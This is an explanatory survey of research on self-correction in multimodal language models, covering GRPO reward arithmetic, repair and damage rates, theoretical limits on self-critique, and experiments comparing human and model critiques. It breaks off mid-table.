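# Limits of self-correction in multimodal language models and whether reinforcement learning extends them

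## Self-correction, multimodal models and the claim that pretraining sets the limit

A multimodal language model takes images, video or audio as input alongside text. A vision-language model is one limited to images and text. One simple remedy for these models' mistakes is self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. But the review draws on the same knowledge, reasoning and vision that produced the answer. Some researchers conclude that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the limit on how useful the review can be. Researchers disagree about whether later training, particularly reinforcement learning, can move that limit.

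*CURV* (2026), a study of chart understanding, describes a typical mistake in which OpenAI's GPT-4o put a red point at about 0.105 when its true value was just above zero. In *Visual Self-Refine* (2026), GPT-4o made errors when transcribing data from another chart and failed to find them when the researchers asked it to check the transcription. The researchers then drew its output onto the chart as yellow markers and showed it the marked picture, and it spotted the discrepancies.

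That single example does not establish an error rate, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. But a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, also misreads numbers. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) classed 22.8% of GPT-5.1's output as wrong values. Neither study covers the leading systems of late 2026.

### How a vision-language model reads a picture

Many of the experiments on self-correction use Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models, which both have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A small connecting network, the merger, converts those vectors into the format that the language model takes. The language model then processes them together with the question. *Visual Self-Refine* builds on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, where each patch measures 28 by 28 pixels, so a square chart 1,036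 pixels wide becomes 37 × 37 = 1,369 vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that these go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token (a word or piece of a word). Qwen3-VL also sends features from three depths of the encoder straight into the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

The encoder processes the picture without the question, so a request to check the answer adds text after the image vectors but doesn't change the encoder's output. Rereading can help if the language model overlooked a difference between 0.01 and 0.1 that the encoder preserved, but it can't restore a difference the encoder blurred. This limit applies even to the one-billion-parameter model in *LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which was built to revisit the image. It passes the image vectors through the same layers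 several times and changes them as it goes, but it doesn't run the encoder again. The yellow markers helped in a different way, by giving GPT-4o's vision a new picture to process.

When a model reviews its first answer, that answer also remains in its context. *CURV* describes the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL matching a chart's lines to the wrong labels at the start of its reasoning and carrying the error through to a wrong answer. A model reviewing such a response would be rereading the wrong labels it had written.

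### What each stage of training changes

Every stage of training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. What differs is where the lesson comes from.

In pretraining, a multimodal model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and images. Qwen3-VL starts from a language model and an image encoder that were already trained. Its developers first trained only the merger that connects them, on 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts together on about 2.1 trillion more. Most of the model's knowledge of the world, and most of its ability to distinguish visual details, has to come from this pretraining or from the earlier training of its parts.

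The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, about 1.2 million of them for Qwen3-VL. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) supplies the training text for a smaller one (the student). The Qwen team distilled with text alone and still reported better reasoning on image tasks, which suggests that weak reasoning, as well as weak visual perception, had been limiting the smaller models. The team also used a variant in which the student writes the response and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's.

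In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, an automatic check marks the final answer right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model has no example answer to copy, so the only outside information it receives is that verdict, at most one bit per attempt. The reasoning part of Qwen3-VL's reinforcement learning used about 30,000 problems, a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining. Its developers nonetheless tried to use this stage to remove false assumptions left by fine-tuning, adding tasks such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading clocks.

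These stages overlap more than their names suggest. Qwen3-VL's pretraining data includes more than 12 million worked solutions to image problems written by a strong reasoning model, which is a form of distillation. Newer systems also do more of their visual learning during pretraining. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, whose developers trained its image encoder from scratch by next-token prediction, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which learned from text and images jointly. Many experiments on reinforcement learning also start with a model that has already had SFT. "Base model" here therefore means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, and a limit found in such a model reflects all of its earlier training, not just pretraining.

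### How GRPO turns right and wrong answers into a lesson

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm behind much of this work. It comes from the DeepSeekMath paper, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

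A positive advantage makes every token of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely. If two of eight attempts at reading a point on a chart are right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages for other splits of a group of eight are as follows.

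| Right attempts out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When only one attempt in a group succeeds, it gets a large advantage, but the group's total update is largest when the attempts split evenly between right and wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the update equals the rewards' standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between the right and wrong attempts. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a model misreads a chart but reaches the right answer by luck, the misreading gets full credit.

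If all eight attempts misread the point, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the question contributes no reward signal to the update. The same happens when all eight are right.

Groups of attempts often provide no training signal because all are wrong or all are right. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that a group of eight contains no success is 0.95 to the eighth power, or 66%. Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight with no signal at 44% on a collection of 215,608 text-only mathematics problems. The problem can grow during training. In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of examples with a usable signal fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 update steps for the 72-billion-parameter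 Qwen2.5-VL. Some developers remove problems that seem too hard before training. For Qwen3-VL's reasoning training, the team discarded any image problem that an early version of its largest model got wrong in all 16 attempts.

GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, but this does not establish that reinforcement learning can only sharpen what a model can already do. First, the signal vanishes because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which is a design choice. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the advantage with a flat +1 for right and −1 for wrong, so a group of failures pushes the model away from all of them. This doesn't identify a right answer, but it raises the odds of at least one success in a later group. Second, developers can make a problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with no successes the "dead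 zone" and brings many of them back within reach by giving the model the opening part of a solution, though this adds outside information that ordinary RLVR lacks. Third, the weights are shared across problems, so practice on charts that the model sometimes reads correctly could improve its reading of charts that it never got right. Experiments would have to show whether this happens.

### Self-correction with and without outside help

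The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) separates three roles: a model that produces an answer, a critic that comments on it, and a refiner that uses the comments to revise it. One model can fill all three roles, but feedback can also come from another trained model, a tool such as a code interpreter, a reference source or an evaluation metric.

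Self-correction is "intrinsic" when nothing outside the model tells it whether or where it went wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of text-only models, introduced the term and raised the question of why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one in the first place. The usual reply is that checking can be easier than answering. For example, it is easier to see that a yellow marker has missed a data point than to read the point's value from the axes. This reply applies only where checking is easier for the model in question, and GPT-4o could not check its answers until someone drew the markers.

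The wording of a self-correction prompt can hint that the answer is wrong. In *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, He, Lin and colleagues (2024) told small vision-language models in one prompt to "find problems with your answer", which presumes there are some. Huang and colleagues were more neutral in one of their default prompts, telling the model that its answer might be right or wrong. Both prompts count as intrinsic because neither depends on whether the answer was right, but the first invites changes to correct answers.

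### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

When a model reviews its answer, a wrong answer can become right, a right answer can become wrong, a right answer can stay right, or a wrong answer can stay wrong (sometimes by turning into a different wrong answer). He and colleagues give examples of the first two outcomes from InternLM-XComposer-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model counted two chairs in a picture and, on review, correctly changed its answer to three, but got the colours of the chairs wrong. When asked about the shape of an object, it correctly answered "cylinder", then changed its answer to "sphere" on review.

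*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for critique and correction of visual reasoning, expresses these outcomes as rates. The repair rate (*VISCO*'s "positive correction ratio") is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right. The damage rate (its "negative correction ratio") is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. Correction gain is the repair rate minus the damage rate. Without this subtraction, a model that changed every answer would get credit for its repairs and no penalty for the damage.

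A positive correction gain does not mean that accuracy went up, because the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. Suppose a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right. It then reviews everything, with a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 15%. The correction gain is a healthy 25 points. Yet the model has repaired 8 of its 20 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of its 80 right ones, so accuracy has dropped from 80% to 76%. In general, with a starting accuracy of a:

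change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × damage rate

A careless review does more harm to a model that is more accurate to begin with. At 80% initial accuracy, the repair rate must be more than four times the damage rate for a review to improve accuracy, while at 50% it only has to be higher than the damage rate.

The same arithmetic explains why some early results looked good. Several studies had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model was right, which makes the damage rate zero because the model never revises a correct answer. Huang and colleagues repeated this setup with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, two rounds of review lowered it to 74.7%.

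### The claim and its three parts

In *SRPO*, a June 2025 paper on training vision-language models to reflect, Wan, Dou and colleagues write that existing reflection methods "struggle to generate meaningful, instructive feedback" because models' reasoning ability and knowledge limits are "largely fixed during initial training". They base this on three papers from the spring of 2025: Gandhi and colleagues on the reasoning habits that let a model improve itself, Yue and colleagues on whether reinforcement learning adds capacity beyond the base model, and Shah and colleagues on reflection during pretraining. On their reading, reinforcement learning activates what a model already has and does not teach it new knowledge or behaviour. They propose combining reflections from a stronger model with a reward for useful reflection, and report that this takes models past the limit set by initial training.

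So the argument contains three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. A model's feedback on its own answer is limited by what the model already knows and sees.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, only brings out abilities that the model already has.
3. Some other training can take the model further.

Theory can partly explain the limit on feedback by identifying when a model's own judgment contains information that its first answer did not. The direct experimental test is to change the source of the critique while the same model does the revising. If accuracy jumps with a better critic, the model could use good feedback but was failing to produce it. Asking models to check their own work shows how often they fail, but less about why. The reason matters because the claim that pretraining sets the limit has two readings. The trivial one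 is that no model can use knowledge it lacks altogether. The stronger one, that a model's self-review already extracts most of what the model knows and sees, fits badly with the yellow markers result, where GPT-4o had enough vision to catch its errors but did not use it to do so until the picture changed.

A model's benchmark scores can rise after reinforcement learning even if the training added no new abilities. A model that used to solve a problem once in 20 tries and now solves it 15 times in 20 is far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. Researchers therefore draw many answers from the base model and the trained model and compare which problems each can solve at least once, a measure known as pass@k. Other studies examine the models' internals to see what the training changed and how much. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning did not consistently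 produce explicit self-correction in their vision-language models, which had not shown it beforehand. This would be expected if a reward can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs, although a longer run or different problems might have produced a different result.

Showing that other training goes further requires well-controlled training experiments that identify the source of any gain. In Wan and colleagues' method, a larger model is given the correct answer and writes the example reflections. If the student improves, it may have learned to reflect, or it may have absorbed some of the teacher's knowledge. Distinguishing these requires one comparison in which the student gets the same teacher and the same problems without the reflections, and another in which it reflects without the teacher. A gain that depends on the teacher would support the third claim without refuting the second.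 To refute the second, a model would have to learn only from being told whether its own attempts were correct, and then solve problems that its base model failed within a large, stated number of tries.

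## Theory: why a model's feedback depends on what it already knows

### When a review pays

A review raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, published an equivalent of the formula for the change in accuracy given earlier. Rearranging it gives the break-even condition, where a is again the starting accuracy:

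repair rate ÷ damage rate > a ÷ (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It rises from four at 80% accuracy to nine at 90% and nineteen at 95%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

The table applies the condition to rates from these two studies. Both used text-only tests, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

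| Model and test | Source | Starting accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Repair ÷ damage | Needed to break even | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 | +7.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | Zhang | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.5 | 6.1 | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 points |
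| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 | −1.5 points |

Olmo corrected the smallest share of its errors but still gained accuracy, because it changed so few right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few errors to correct that its accuracy still fell.

Telling a model to be more critical doesn't avoid the condition, because the repair and damage rates tend to rise and fall together. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for errors, its average repair rate over three tests rose from 29% to 49%, but its damage rate also rose, from 9% to 32%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered both rates.

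### Detecting an error and fixing it

To repair an error, a model normally has to detect it and then find the right answer. To spoil a right answer, it has to doubt it and then replace it with a wrong one. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, express the change in accuracy in these terms:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × detection rate × fixing rate − a × false-doubt rate × spoiling rate

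Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. On review, it detects half of its 30 errors and fixes 40% of those 15, which gains 6 right answers. It also flags 10% of its 70 right answers as wrong and changes half of those 7 to wrong answers, which loses 3.5. Accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5%. If the model instead flags 20% of its right answers, it loses 7 and accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, even though it finds and fixes errors just as well.

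More rounds of review would not rescue the second model. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the repair and damage rates for a question stay the same from round to round, the chance of a right answer converges to:

repair rate ÷ (repair rate + damage rate)

In the example, the repair rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% and the damage rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so accuracy would rise from 70% towards 80%. With twice as many false doubts, the damage rate would be 10% and accuracy would fall towards 67%. These figures assume every question has the same rates. On a real test, some errors are easier to fix than others, so the rates may change after the first round.

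Models can also correct errors they did not detect. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The Claude model must have corrected many errors without detecting them, perhaps by solving the problems from scratch.

Some apparent repairs only change an answer's format. If a scoring program can't read the first answer, it marks that answer wrong, and a readable version of the same answer then counts as a repair. Chen and colleagues examined 12 combinations of model and text-only task in which unreadable answers were fairly common. Overall, changes in readability affected accuracy in these combinations more than changes from one readable answer to another did.

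### What a critique can and cannot add

The arithmetic doesn't explain why a model should be poor at detecting its own errors. One possible reason is that its critique contains no new information. Call the image vectors V, the question Q, the first answer A, the critique C and the right answer Y. The model computes A and C from V and Q, using fixed weights and some random sampling, and the randomness has no connection to Y. Someone who had V and Q, and unlimited computing power, would therefore learn nothing more about Y from reading A and C:

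I(Y; A, C | V, Q) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing A and C reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has V and Q.

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a language model therefore can't create information it lacks by training on its own output. They describe any improvement as "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one", in which the model's hidden knowledge becomes easier to reach.

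A critique can still help, because the model may need more computation to use the information already there. For example, the digits of a large number determine its prime factors, but finding those factors takes computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information that accounts for the observer's computing power. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can increase through computation. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing a critique gives it more steps to work on the same vectors. A model that has misread a point on a chart might compare the point with each gridline in turn and find the mistake.

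Huang, Block and colleagues also found signs of such unused knowledge. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one that the model gave the highest probability. Across seven language models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than the usual shortcut of picking the most likely token at each step, although the model received no outside feedback.

A vision-language model depends heavily on what its image vectors preserve. *Position* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts an upper limit on the model's error. The limit is a multiple of the sum of what the encoder misses in the picture and what is lost when the connecting network converts the encoder's output for the language model. Some error is unavoidable if pictures with different right answers produce the same vectors, though the upper limit doesn't show that the error is large.

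How often image encoders lose visual detail is an empirical question. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small decoder reconstructed recognisable pictures from the output of several image encoders, so a good deal of detail must survive encoding. But a reconstructed chart could be recognisable even if the encoder had lost the difference between 0.01 and 0.1.

*MIRL* (2026) places the bottleneck later, in the description of the picture that a model writes before it starts to reason. It argues that the answer can't use anything the description leaves out. That would be a strict limit only if the model reasoned from its description alone, but the image vectors stay in the context, and the model can go back to them.

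Models often fail to correct an error even when they have the information to do so. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten open vision-language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters by inserting a false statement about the picture at the start of their reasoning. On questions about everyday scenes that the models could answer unaided, they recovered only 50% of the time on average, compared with 86% when a text description replaced the picture.

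Some kinds of feedback do add information. A new crop of the picture gives the model vectors it didn't have before, as the yellow markers did for GPT-4o, and a tool can return a result from outside the model. A training reward depends on the right answer, so it carries information about Y that the model's own critique can't supply. Training on that reward also changes the weights, which the argument above assumes are fixed. The argument therefore limits what a model can gain from reviewing an answer, but it doesn't rule out learning something new through reinforcement learning.

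### The generation-verification gap

Even without new information, a model's judgment of its own answers is useful if it favours right ones over wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = J(f[w]) − J(f)

In this formula, f is the model's distribution over answers and J is the average accuracy of answers drawn from it. The distribution f[w] comes from multiplying each answer's probability by a weight w, which depends on the model's own score for that answer, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In most of the experiments, the weight was 1 for answers that scored above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The gap was therefore the accuracy of the answers the model kept minus the accuracy of all 128 answers drawn for each question.

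Selecting among answers is easier than revising one. Suppose the model from the worked example has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and rejects half of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 63 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so 81% of the answers it keeps are right, a gap of 11 points over its starting accuracy. The same judgment gained only 2.5 points in revision, where the model also had to produce a better answer. In this simple case, the gap is positive whenever the model rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, whatever its starting accuracy. A model can therefore have a positive gap and still lose accuracy when it revises.

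A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. They measured both gaps in text-only models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mostly with no training beyond pretraining. On two sets of mathematics problems, small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap under nearly all methods of checking. One exception was Qwen-2 0.5B, which had a gap of 3.4 points under one method.

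As models got larger, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute when the models reasoned in writing before scoring each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers suspect the relationship is linear, which would mean that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the gap. The relative gap showed this trend only with some checking methods, and the absolute gap did not show it.

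Another experiment suggests why the absolute gap didn't grow. When one model checked another's answers, the gap was larger with a larger checker but smaller with a stronger answerer, because the stronger answerer's remaining errors were harder to spot. These effects work against each other when a single model does both jobs.

The scaling result supports the claim that a model's feedback depends on its pretraining. It doesn't show that pretraining sets a final limit, because the main experiments left out models that had been trained further after pretraining. The experiments also suggest a limit on what a model can achieve by training on its own judgments. When the researchers repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had approved, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

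### Checking a fact and checking a proof

The usual reason for expecting a gap between producing answers and checking them comes from complexity theory. For many problems, checking a solution takes far less computation than finding one. For example, a reader can test each step of a proof against the steps before it without knowing how to discover the proof. A bare fact, such as the date of a treaty, has no steps to test, so a model without outside sources can only check it against the same memory that produced it.

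Song and colleagues tested both kinds of problem. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters had gaps of less than one point, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, which anyone can check by applying the rules, the 72-billion-parameter model started at 9% accuracy and gained 17 points by checking. The models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, which suggests that a problem can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a small model to check.

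Revision shows a similar contrast. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on text-only tasks. On logic puzzles whose answers must satisfy a list of explicit conditions, self-review removed 66% of errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, self-review changed 6% to 9% of all answers from right to wrong, and accuracy rose by only 1 to 7 percentage points.

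Checking a fact from memory can still help, because a model may recognise a fact it can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them in text. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. GPT-5.4 also recognised real facts better than it recalled them. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, it recalled the score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

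This seems to conflict with the near-zero gap on trivia, but the two studies used candidate answers from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested answers they supplied, so the model didn't have to recall them. In self-correction, the model generates the candidates, and its wrong answers are likely to be ones it rates as plausible. A model that can recognise a fact but not recall it will also rarely generate the right answer, so it will rarely have the chance to recognise it.

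Recognition can also be out of date. When the researchers trained models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one as correct. Such a model could review an outdated answer and fail to flag the error. Extra reasoning may not help either. In tests of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models on real facts, more reasoning effort did not close the gap between recognition and recall.

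Questions about images often require both kinds of checking. If a model adds two values from a chart, it can check the addition step by step, as in a proof. To check the values themselves, it has to consult the same image vectors again, which is more like checking a fact from memory. Models should therefore catch arithmetic slips more easily than misreadings, but these experiments used only text, so they can't confirm that.

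### Where the habit of checking comes from

A model that can check its work may still not do so unprompted. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah and colleagues at Essential AI looked for signs of reflection in 40 snapshots of the text-only OLMo-2 models from different points in pretraining. They gave each snapshot a worked solution that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. In some tests another model had inserted the error, and in others the solution was the OLMo-2 model's own failed attempt.

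Testing the snapshots on six sets of problems gave 240 combinations of snapshot and problem set. The models recovered from planted errors at least once in 231 of them, and from their own errors at least once in 154. A single success is a low bar, but recovery from planted errors also improved with pretraining. Its correlation with the logarithm of compute averaged 0.76.

The models learned to acknowledge their errors more readily than to fix them. With more compute, they acknowledged mistakes more often on all six problem sets (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88). Correlations between compute and reaching the right answer were mostly weaker, from 0.09 to 0.69. The test was especially hard because it included only questions that every snapshot of the same model size had failed.

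These results show that reflection can appear before any reinforcement learning. They don't show that it would raise accuracy in normal use, because every solution in the test was wrong. A model that abandoned its answer whenever it read "Wait," would not be marked down on this test, so we don't know how often reflection would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's existing habits affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. They gave two text-only models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, a game of combining numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen was much more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon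 failing approaches, set subgoals and work backwards from the target.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet demonstrated them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. Demonstrations with wrong final answers worked equally well, so Llama did not need correct solutions to copy. Demonstrations of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, which rules out longer responses as the explanation.

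The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four habits, and reinforcement learning again brought the model up to Qwen's level. The same amount of text with few signs of the habits brought little improvement.

Wan and colleagues cite this study to support their view that initial training largely fixes what a model can do. It does show that reinforcement learning can depend heavily on what the model does beforehand, at least for two small models and one number game. But pretraining had not permanently fixed Llama's limit, since a few million tokens of extra text moved it, while a typical pretraining run uses trillions. Llama still got its new habits from Claude's demonstrations or from text that a larger Qwen model had selected and rewritten. We don't know whether it could have acquired them from rewards alone, with a longer run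 or different problems.

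## Experiments that change who supplies the feedback

A model that habitually checks its work gains little if its checks are poor. To measure how much the quality of the check matters, researchers give a model critiques of the same answer from different sources and have it revise that answer in response to each critique.

A second version of the experiment puts the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own output, so that only the error's apparent author changes. If the model corrects the error only when it appears in the user's message, it had the knowledge to correct it in both cases.

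### Human and model critiques of the same answers

Wu and colleagues ran the first version in December 2024 on 24 vision-language models. They took questions about images from 18 existing datasets, some testing reasoning, such as mathematics and science, and others testing perception, such as counting and reading text. Seven models answered the questions, giving up to five sentences of reasoning each time. The resulting 1,645 question-answer pairs contained 5,604 reasoning steps. Human annotators labelled each step right or wrong and explained each error. There were 502 wrong answers and another 179 that were right despite a faulty step.

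The 24 models then did two tasks. In the first, a model judged each step and the final answer, and explained any errors. In the second, it revised the answer using either the annotators' critique or its own. The table gives results for eight of the models.

| Model | Critique score | Correction gain with human critique | Correction gain with own critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |
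| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 42.6 | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 37.4 | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| InternVL2-76B | 26.4 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.7 | 50.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 7.5 | 2.3 | −17.9 |

Every model that could revise its answers gained more from the human critique than from its own. GPT-4o's correction gain was 76.2 points with the human critique and 28.8 with its own. Qwen2-VL-72B lost more correct answers than it gained when it used its own critiques. Because 1,143 of the original answers were already correct, it had to fix wrong answers at about 2.3 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones to break even.

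The critique score is the geometric mean of three F1 scores, for judging final answers, judging steps and explaining errors. An F1 score is high only if a model flags most of the real errors and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o had the best critique score of any model, 52.4. It scored 63.0 on answers, 57.2 on steps and 39.8 on explanations, so it often detected an error but failed to explain it. Most models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did worse than random guessing at judging answers and steps.

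A person scored 86.5, but this figure overstates how well people do. To save money, the researchers gave their annotator the right answers and used only 265 of the items.

The models that wrote better critiques were not always better at using the human ones. Qwen2-VL-72B wrote better critiques than the 7-billion-parameter version but improved less when given the human critiques. InternVL2-76B wrote weak critiques but used the human ones almost as well as GPT-4o did. DeepSeek-VL-7B barely improved with them, so poor feedback only partly explains why some models fail to correct themselves.

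### How the models' critiques failed

Models were worse at critiquing perception than reasoning. GPT-4o scored 46.8 on perception tasks and 55.7 on reasoning tasks, while the human annotator did slightly better on perception. The researchers examined 100 examples by hand to see why critiques failed. On reasoning tasks, perception errors were the sole cause of 38% of the failures and contributed to another 22%. This fits the earlier prediction that models should catch arithmetic errors more easily than misreadings.

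The models also rarely marked anything wrong. LLaVA-v1.6-34B flagged only 5.7% of what it judged, although about 30% of the answers and 24% of the steps contained errors. But when a model did flag a step, it tended to mark later steps wrong too, even if they didn't depend on the faulty one. In a test that inserted a mistake into the middle of correct reasoning, the models rejected many more of the sound steps that followed.

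Wu and colleagues designed a method called LookBack to make models check the picture. The model first turns each step of its reasoning into short questions. For example, the claim that a toilet is directly behind a cat becomes "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?" The model then answers each question from the picture, without access to the original reasoning, and uses the answers to write its critique.

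LookBack raised GPT-4o's correction gain from 28.8 to 34.9 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 24.9 to 36.4. Across four models, critique scores rose by an average of 13.4 points on perception tasks and 7.1 on reasoning tasks. The images and the models' weights stayed the same, so the ordinary critiques must have left some of the models' knowledge and vision unused. However, LookBack closed only about an eighth of the gap to human critique for GPT-4o and about a fifth for Gemini.

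Training after pretraining helped too. Among the open models, LLaVA-Critic-72B, which its developers fine-tuned to give critiques, was the best critic and improved the most from its own critiques.

### What a human critique gives away

The comparison is hard to interpret because the answers came from GPT-4o, three InternVL2 models and three LLaVA-v1.6 models, so a model's "own" critique was often a critique of another model's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro never reviewed an answer they had written. A strong model can repair a weak model's mistake by solving the problem itself, so Claude's and Gemini's gains of about 25 points probably overstate how well they would correct their own errors. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the final answer, Claude still gained 25.6 points, so it may have been solving many of the problems afresh without looking for the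 faulty step.

The other difficulty is that a human critique can contain the answer. If a model has called a white door brown, an annotator who explains the error will probably write that the door is white. On a yes-or-no question, the word "incorrect" is enough to reveal the answer. The annotators saw the picture themselves and knew the right answer, so their critiques carried information that the model's own could not. GPT-4o's 47-point gap between the two kinds of critique therefore reflects both its weakness as a critic and the annotators' extra information.

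*Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, April 2024) tested feedback that revealed much less. Models had to name the object in a given region of a picture. One test used 100 pictures from ADE20k, a collection of crowded scenes with 150 categories of object, so telling a model that its label was wrong ruled out only one category.

The researchers compared three kinds of feedback. In the first, the model reread its answer with the instruction "Carefully review and refine your answer". In the second, it looked at a cropped or marked version of the picture, judged whether its label was correct, and revised based on that verdict. In the third, a checker with the answer key told it whether its label was right. The table gives accuracy on ADE20k after the last round of feedback, which was round three, four or five, depending on the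 model and method.

| Model | First answer | After rereading | After checking an altered picture | After correct verdicts |
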